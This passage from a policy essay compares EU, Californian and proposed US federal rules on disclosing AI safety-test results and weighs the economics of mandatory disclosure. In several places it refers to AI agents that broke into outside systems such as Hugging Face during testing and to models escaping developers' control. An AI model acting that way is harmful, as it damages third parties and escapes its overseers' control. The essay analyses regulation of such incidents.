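Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the laws faster, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked a group of experts to consider whether verification organisations should work inside frontier developers and check the documents that SB 53 requires. These independent auditors could catch a summary that left out the most worrying result, because they would have seen the test itself.

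The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after the suit against OpenAI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order a dangerous model to be shut down. None of these proposals is law. The power to order a shutdown would be a stronger version of the shutdown provision that legislators removed to pass SB 53.

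## The European Union: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

The European Union's AI Act already includes some of what Newsom's advisers recommended for California. Developers of the most capable models must test them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a dangerous model off the market. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, can obtain far more detail about their tests than California's officials can, but the public has a weaker claim to that information than the Office does.

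### The duties in the Act

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced abilities and could spread widely across the EU. In *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the European Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so it would cover the well-funded start-up that escapes most of SB 53.

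Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires a developer of such a model to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Unlike the tobacco and chemical laws, Article 55 requires companies to look for dangers, so a company that skipped testing would violate it.

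Article 55 does not require the company to publish its findings. Anything the authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets, is confidential, as the legal guide *Article 55* explains.

It is also unclear what the duty to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" means in practice, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act.

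The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory would therefore give the AI Office a manipulation result that it could keep private under California's law.

Signatories must also define "measurable" levels of risk, add a margin for error, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This addresses part of Stelling and colleagues' criticism of vague thresholds, though companies still choose where to set them.

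### What goes into a Model Report

For each model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It begins by describing the model, how the company trained it and how people use it, including any use in developing or testing other models.

The company must then give "a detailed justification" for judging the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

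The report must also include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The company must explain how it ran and scored each test and, where such a comparison applies, how people performed on it. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks. A reader with those samples can look for problems that a score doesn't show, such as a model that failed only because its software crashed.

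In a Model Report, the company describes its safeguards and their known limitations, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the following six months. The report should therefore contain at least some of the forecast that Anthropic gave investors but left out of its system card.

The report to the regulator also includes outside evaluators' reports, where confidentiality allows. A company may do without outside evaluators only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company must also report developments that change the risks more generally, such as a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read.

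The AI Office must have the report by the time the company places the model on the EU market. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and if it submits an interim version with the justification and the wider developments without delay. The detailed test results could therefore reach the regulator three weeks after customers get the model. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

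The deadline depends on market release, so a model that a company uses only internally does not trigger a report. Developers must still notify the Commission that they are developing a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office should know it exists.

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined", for instance by a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. If the company changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

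If OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to break into Hugging Face, the company could still have had to revise its report to the AI Office, while American law might have required nothing.

### When the public gets a summary

Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and signatories can remove passages that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

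The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgment. It could argue that publication adds nothing once the AI Office has the full report. Critics could reply that outside experts often notice what a company and a regulator miss, which makes publication necessary for assessing almost any serious risk. A developer that releases the same model in California would have to publish a report there anyway.

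Companies need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must pose no materially different danger. This spares companies from publishing a summary for every small variant, but the reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code existed and was never assessed under it.

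### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to the harm is enough.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
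| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Code therefore provides for both the early alert and the later analysis that were needed in the Hugging Face case.

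The cyberattack category also fits the 2026 break-ins much better than California's definition does. Google learned of its three cases by late July. If they were serious enough to require a report, it was due in early August, more than six weeks before the public heard about them. But the report would have gone to authorities, and the Code does not require companies to tell the public about incidents.

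### Who has signed

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to test results. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Meta therefore has to test a model with systemic risk and report serious incidents, but it has not committed to five random samples or a five-day deadline. The Commission would have to decide case by case whether Meta's alternatives are adequate.

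### The Commission's first requests

The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and order corrective measures. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53.

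The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written by a lawyer who represents AI providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that some developers of the most advanced models received requests about safety, separate from the requests to more than 30 companies often mentioned in news reports, which concerned copyright. The safety questions covered protection against theft, the access that outside evaluators receive, and monitoring after release.

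In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. But she said that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre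 incidentes com IA* (2026). She did not identify those cases, so it is unclear whether a company had missed a deadline or had not noticed what its agents were doing.

The Act also may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the official's argument some support, because it refers to risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale. Signatories also promised to report incidents throughout a model's life. By mid-October the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty, and in November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next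 step.

The AI Office may struggle to read everything it is entitled to. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists now supports the office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

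In an open letter, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers called on EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### One biology result, two readers

The table shows what the Code would entitle each reader to know if Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 in the EU. It covers the biology exercise that led the company to place the model below CB-2.

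| Information | The AI Office | The public |
|---|---|---|
| The scores and how graders awarded them | All of it | A high-level description, if a summary is necessary |
| The level that would have counted as too dangerous | Yes, in measurable terms, with the safety margin | Only if the company includes it |
| What participants typed and what the model answered | At least five random samples, and more on request | Nothing |
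| The risk with and without safeguards | Yes | A high-level description at most |
| The AI Office's view of the company's conclusion | Yes | Only if the office publicises it |

Anthropic published more than this minimum, including the scores. But a biologist at the AI Office could read the exchanges themselves and judge whether the graders had been too harsh, or whether a slightly more skilled participant could have turned a weak plan into a workable one. Anthropic could not safely publish those exchanges if they contained techniques that would help someone make a weapon. Companies may also be more candid in a document that rivals, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will not read.

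However, outsiders cannot check the biologist's reading. If the AI Office accepted Anthropic's argument about poor judgment too easily, nobody else would have the samples needed to object. Doctors likewise could not check Purdue's withdrawal data, whereas the Midas Project could use published documents to challenge OpenAI.

Confidential reports are also less useful to other developers. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office about its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic might not have searched its old test runs until the office passed on a warning, and the office might never have done so.

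The Code does give outsiders one way to check a company's claims. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Evaluators who follow the Code's conditions may publish what they find, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A biologist outside the AI Office could therefore repeat an exercise like Anthropic's and report a different result. The company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators but must publish them.

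## Proposals before the US Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills on AI safety tests but had not yet agreed on a federal rule. Some of the bills would inform the public of the results, while others would send information to the Commerce Department, hired auditors or the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency.

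In the table, "not reported" means that press and legal accounts of the proposal give no such detail.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | Trigger | What they receive | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Systems Transparency Act | The public | A new or substantially changed model | The data the model collects, safeguards for users, measures against misuse and dangerous operation | Not reported | Amount not reported; the Federal Trade Commission enforces |
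| Anthropic's draft bill | The public, the Commerce Department and registered evaluators | A new model or a major safety incident | A safety plan, a report on the model, incident reports | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | Not reported |
| FRONTIER Act | The public, the Commerce Department and auditors | A new or substantially modified model, or a critical safety incident | Assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, incident reports | By deployment; 72 hours for most incidents | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
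| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The first release of a model, or its release after substantial changes | Access to the model, information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans | Before release; the NSA then has 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Not reported |

### Bills for publication

Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford put forward the AI Systems Transparency Act on 24 September. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it against certain AI companies. The bill covers open-source and closed models, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

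WGMD's list of required disclosures includes safeguards but not test results. A developer could accurately describe its filter against requests about biological weapons without publishing how often testers got past it.

An earlier House bill addresses testing more directly. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs unveiled the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The FTC would write the rules. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that the sponsors want developers to document their testing before commercial release, and to describe a model's precautions on subjects such as biological weapons. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models.

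Anthropic's proposals have become more demanding since July 2025. The company's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published that month, would require large developers to publish a system card when they release a new model or give an existing one a substantial new capability. The card would summarise the tests, their results and the required safeguards. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, if they briefly justified each omission.

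An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but companies would have 30 days to fix them. A company that left out a bad result might therefore avoid a penalty by adding it after someone noticed. The framework also covered only two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and models that act against the intentions of their developers and users, so it would not have applied to a criminal using a model for hacking.

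In 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks as well as report on them publicly. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

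The draft would make it hard for the government to stop a release. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it. The department could ask only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk on the scale that California's law treats as catastrophic, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. In June, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, and the draft would grant a narrow version of it.

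Anthropic would itself have to follow these rules, but it already publishes safety frameworks and system cards, so the publication requirements would be a smaller burden for it than for a rival that publishes little.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of the bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that Obernolte introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee.

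The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it deployed a new frontier model. The report would have to cover each catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its safety framework, and the results. Only "large" developers would need a framework, so smaller ones might have no such assessments to report.

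A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition could cover well-funded start-ups that are exempt from most of California's requirements.

The bill would fix several weaknesses in California's law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose content California leaves largely to the companies. Developers would have to send this official an unredacted copy of any report they redacted, whereas in California they only have to keep one. Each year an independent auditor would check whether each large developer had followed its framework, and the developer would have to publish the audit report, with redactions.

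However, the bill is more lenient than California's law on false statements. It forbids inaccurate statements in a transparency report only if the developer makes them "knowingly", so the government would need evidence of what the company knew. A developer that cancelled a release because of a frightening result would still not have to publish the result. If the developer was large and kept using the model internally, it would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

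The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Its staff could see unredacted records and question the company's employees. At least every six months, they would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, even if the company had fully followed its own framework. The department and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days.

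To judge safeguards adequate, the verifier must find that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison is hard because nobody can reliably estimate either one. A verifier who expected great medical advances from a model could approve it despite a risk that another verifier would reject.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell the police within 24 hours. Unlike in California, loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would fit the definition more easily. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could dispute that the term applied.

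These incident reports would be confidential, although state attorneys general could choose to receive them. Congress and the president would get only anonymised totals once a year. Fines would accumulate daily, so a report filed 28 days late could cost a developer up to $28 million.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill would let the government act before going to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, redacted where necessary, so the public would eventually learn of a danger serious enough to suspend a model.

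### Review by the government, compulsory or voluntary

The American AI Security Act would give test results to intelligence officials before a model is released. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and the House sent it to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

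NSA reviewers could study details too dangerous to publish. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such a review. But MeriTalk mentions no duty to publish the reviewers' findings, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. If an understaffed agency did miss it, a dangerous model might be released without the public knowing that the review was unfinished.

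President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord raised the possibility of future regulation but focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. An auditor could tell a company something its own staff had missed, but a court could not punish the company under the accord for ignoring the advice.

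Senators also tried to write a compulsory scheme. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, negotiated over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

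Another attempt failed at about the same time, when a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Belmore (2026) reported this on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. One senator's objection stops a bill from passing by unanimous consent, but it does not prevent a later vote.

### Should federal law override the states?

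The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws this provision targets. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws in these areas.

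AI companies have asked for one federal transparency rule instead of several state rules, Bloomberg Government reports. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

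State laws differ, for instance, on how quickly developers must report incidents and whether they need an annual audit. But these laws put most of their duties on a few very large companies, which could reuse much of the same paperwork in each state. The industry's argument is therefore stronger when it concerns the burden that laws in many more states might create than when it concerns the present burden.

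Opponents of an override want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked for this in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They also argued that transparency would fall short without binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and called for compulsory independent audits. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had said in June that state lawmakers protected families while Congress stalled. The record on frontier AI so far supports his claim, since three states have passed laws and Congress has not.

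Opponents of the FRONTIER Act can also object to its timing. The bill does not delay the override, but developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. States might therefore be unable to enforce their own rules for months before the federal replacements existed. The override also has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft. It would probably prevent California from adopting the independent testing and wider incident reporting that Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

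States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses in general, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. Any part of the case that relied on SB 53 would be in doubt.

The Trump administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

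### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the wider package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her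 version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

Those changes would meet the coalition's main objection on state law, but they would remove the single national rule that companies and many Republicans wanted. Democrats would find it hard to pass a bill without Republican votes, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, four more than they will have. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

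Democrats have not settled on a bill of their own either. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation, and lawmakers still disagreed about overriding state law. A proposal from the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to report dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards as well as loss of control, according to Crowell & Moring. A developer might then have to report a danger it found in testing even if the model had not attacked anyone.

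Congress can also obtain information without passing a law. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January they will control the committees that can subpoena company records.

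## Why require disclosure, and would firms then test less?

The sponsors of the disclosure bills in Congress assume that AI developers will not publish enough about their safety tests unless the law makes them. A well-known economic argument implies that no such law is necessary. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reasoned that customers treat a company's silence as bad news, so every company except the worst will choose to disclose.

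### Three developers and their customers

Suppose three developers each know how safe their own model is. Customers would pay 90 for a safe model, 60 for a middling one and 30 for a dangerous one. They know there is one of each, but not which is which.

If none of the three developers publishes its test results, customers pay the average, 60. The developer of the safe model can earn 90 by publishing, so it does. The other two models are now worth 45 on average, so the developer of the middling model publishes too and earns 60. Customers can then work out that the one developer that hasn't published has the dangerous model.

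Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, a legal duty would add paperwork and reveal nothing new, but it often fails in other markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research and gives the example of restaurants, which usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them. Unravelling has not happened in the Chinese AI market either, where SemiAnalysis found no published safety results for most releases.

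### Why silence can pay

The argument assumes that every company knows how good its product is. In practice, outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, modeled this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that companies with bad news can hide among those with no news.

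Suppose the example also includes three developers that have never tested their models, which are worth 60 on average. The safe and middling developers still publish their results. Customers can't tell which of the four silent developers is hiding a danger, so they pay each one the average value of 52.5. The developer of the dangerous model gets 52.5 for something worth 30, and the untested developers get less than 60 because customers suspect them of hiding something.

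The unravelling argument also assumes that companies can prove their published claims to customers, for example by having a reputable outsider confirm them. Evaluators such as METR partly fill this role in AI, but they rely on access and evidence from the developer.

An outside certifier may also have reasons to be lenient. Dranove and Jin cite credit rating agencies, which are chosen and paid by the issuers whose bonds they rate, and American garages that test car emissions, which can attract business by passing cars that should fail. Some local authorities send anonymous testers to check on the garages. An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer would have the same reason to be lenient.

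Companies that design their own tests also have little reason to make them informative. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose which test to run and whether to reveal the result. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests would probably dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. Google gave a pass/fail result when it reported that Argon had met its launch thresholds.

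People may not be wary enough of silence, even when it is a bad sign. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one participant held private information and another had to guess it. The first revealed the information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many guessers trusted silence too much unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes. AI customers rarely get such feedback about catastrophic risks, because they can't see what a developer left out and the catastrophe may never happen.

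Firms in an industry can also all prefer not to disclose a danger their products share. Some cigarettes were less harmful than others, yet no manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking. Dranove and Jin cite the explanation that disclosure would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. The developer of the safest AI model could likewise lose customers if its published test results alerted them to a danger they had not considered.

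The most serious gap in the unravelling argument for AI is that the people harmed may not be customers. Unravelling depends on customers paying less for a dangerous product, which they will do if the danger is to themselves. A software company that buys a coding model has much less reason to pay extra for one that can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which hadn't bought the model being tested. Such victims can't punish a firm for withholding its test results by buying from someone else, so market pressure doesn't protect them, however well-informed the customers are.

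### When rivals publish less

Competition can make a careful developer publish less than it would like. If the developer reports a worrying result and its rivals report nothing, some customers may conclude that its model is the dangerous one. Each company may therefore prefer to withhold such results, even if all would accept a rule that made everyone publish.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, saying a mandate would create "a level playing field". IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes the company's warning that without the law, developers of more powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic said it already followed the rules it was asking for.

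Stanford's transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with this argument, but companies may have published less for other reasons. Disclosure by one company can also lead to disclosure by others, as when OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

A mandate can distort companies' behaviour in other ways. Dranove and Jin describe how public scorecards for hospitals may encourage them to avoid the sickest patients, who would lower their scores. If a product has several qualities and the law requires companies to disclose only one, they may improve that one and neglect the rest. Under SB 53, an AI developer could focus on the catastrophic risks it must report on and spend less on studying how its products affect users' mental health.

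Disclosure also costs money. In a 1982 model by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, forcing companies to disclose wastes resources when cost is their only reason for not disclosing. This objection is weak for the largest AI developers, which already write most of the documents the laws require, but stronger for a small company that would have to hire people to run and describe tests.

### How a duty can discourage testing

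The strongest objection to a disclosure duty is that companies may test less if they must reveal whatever they find.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, described a paradox in which a seller will test its product and reveal the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may decline to test if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that a silent seller is hiding something, which pushes it to test and publish. When the law requires sellers to reveal what they know, customers can take silence as a sign that the seller has no results to disclose, so it can skip testing without arousing that suspicion.

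Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, developed the objection into a full model. Each company can pay for a test that reveals *h*, the harm its product is expected to cause. If customers believe the harm is *h*, the company's profit is π(*h*), which falls as *h* rises. E stands for the average over all possible test results.

If the company must publish, the value of testing to it is:

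E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

This is the average profit when everyone knows the harm, minus the profit when customers assume an average level of harm. The difference is positive because the company can adjust its price to what it learns.

If disclosure is voluntary, customers infer some level of harm *H* from silence. The value of testing can then be written as:

E[max(π(*h*) − π(*H*), 0)]

When disclosure is voluntary, a good test result raises a company's profit, and the company can stay silent about a bad one and earn as much as if it had never tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing is always worth more to the company under this rule than under mandatory disclosure, because the company can hide bad results and also escape some of the suspicion that falls on untested products.

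In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they could not find a simple rule for when each one does. A duty to disclose lets customers learn about bad results and trust that a company that reports nothing has no results. But more companies test when disclosure is voluntary, so customers hear more good news.

Firms may test too little under a duty to disclose, because a company usually captures only part of the benefit that its information brings to customers (exactly half, if demand is linear). Some tests that would be worth running for society are therefore not worth running for the company. The freedom to hide bad results gives companies more reason to test, which partly makes up for this.

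Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure can then do better. AI developers probably fit this description, because they train a model and use it internally before they run many of their formal tests.

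### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how large the effect might be. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a test that costs 10. Its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the test is always right. A good result earns the company 50 in extra business. A bad result costs it 300 if published. If the company keeps a bad result quiet, it still loses 20, because staff might leak the result and the company might have to spend money on safeguards.

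Publishing a bad test result could be expensive, partly because of lawsuits. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, said consumers could use the disclosures required by SB 53 as evidence in claims of unfair or deceptive trade practices.

With no duty to publish, the company can expect to gain this much from testing:

(0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 20) − 10 = 26

With a duty to publish, the calculation becomes:

(0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 300) − 10 = −30

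A company that doesn't test gains and loses nothing, so it will test if it can keep bad results quiet but not if it must publish them. Among 100 such models, about 20 would be dangerous. If disclosure were optional, only the developers would know which 20, and if it were required, nobody would know because the developers wouldn't test.

Safety tests have some value even when the results stay private, because a developer that finds a danger can add safeguards. DuPont, for example, protected some of its workers without telling the EPA what it knew. A badly designed disclosure law could discourage testing and so remove that protection without informing anyone.

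No fine for concealment, however heavy, could by itself persuade this company both to run the test and to publish a bad result. Once the company has a bad result, it saves 280 by hiding it, so it would publish only if it expected to pay more than that for concealment. But if it expected to pay even 130, it would not run the test in the first place.

A fine for failing to test could make testing the cheaper choice. If a company were certain to be fined for skipping the test, the fine would have to be more than 30. If regulators caught only one untested model in ten, it would have to be more than 300. The EU's AI Act already requires testing, whereas under SB 53 California can fine a large developer for skipping a test only if the developer had promised to run it.

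The company might also respond by running a worse test. Suppose a quick version costs 2, detects one dangerous model in four, and produces a bad result 5% of the time. Suppose also that outsiders can't distinguish it from the thorough version. The table shows what the company can expect from each choice.

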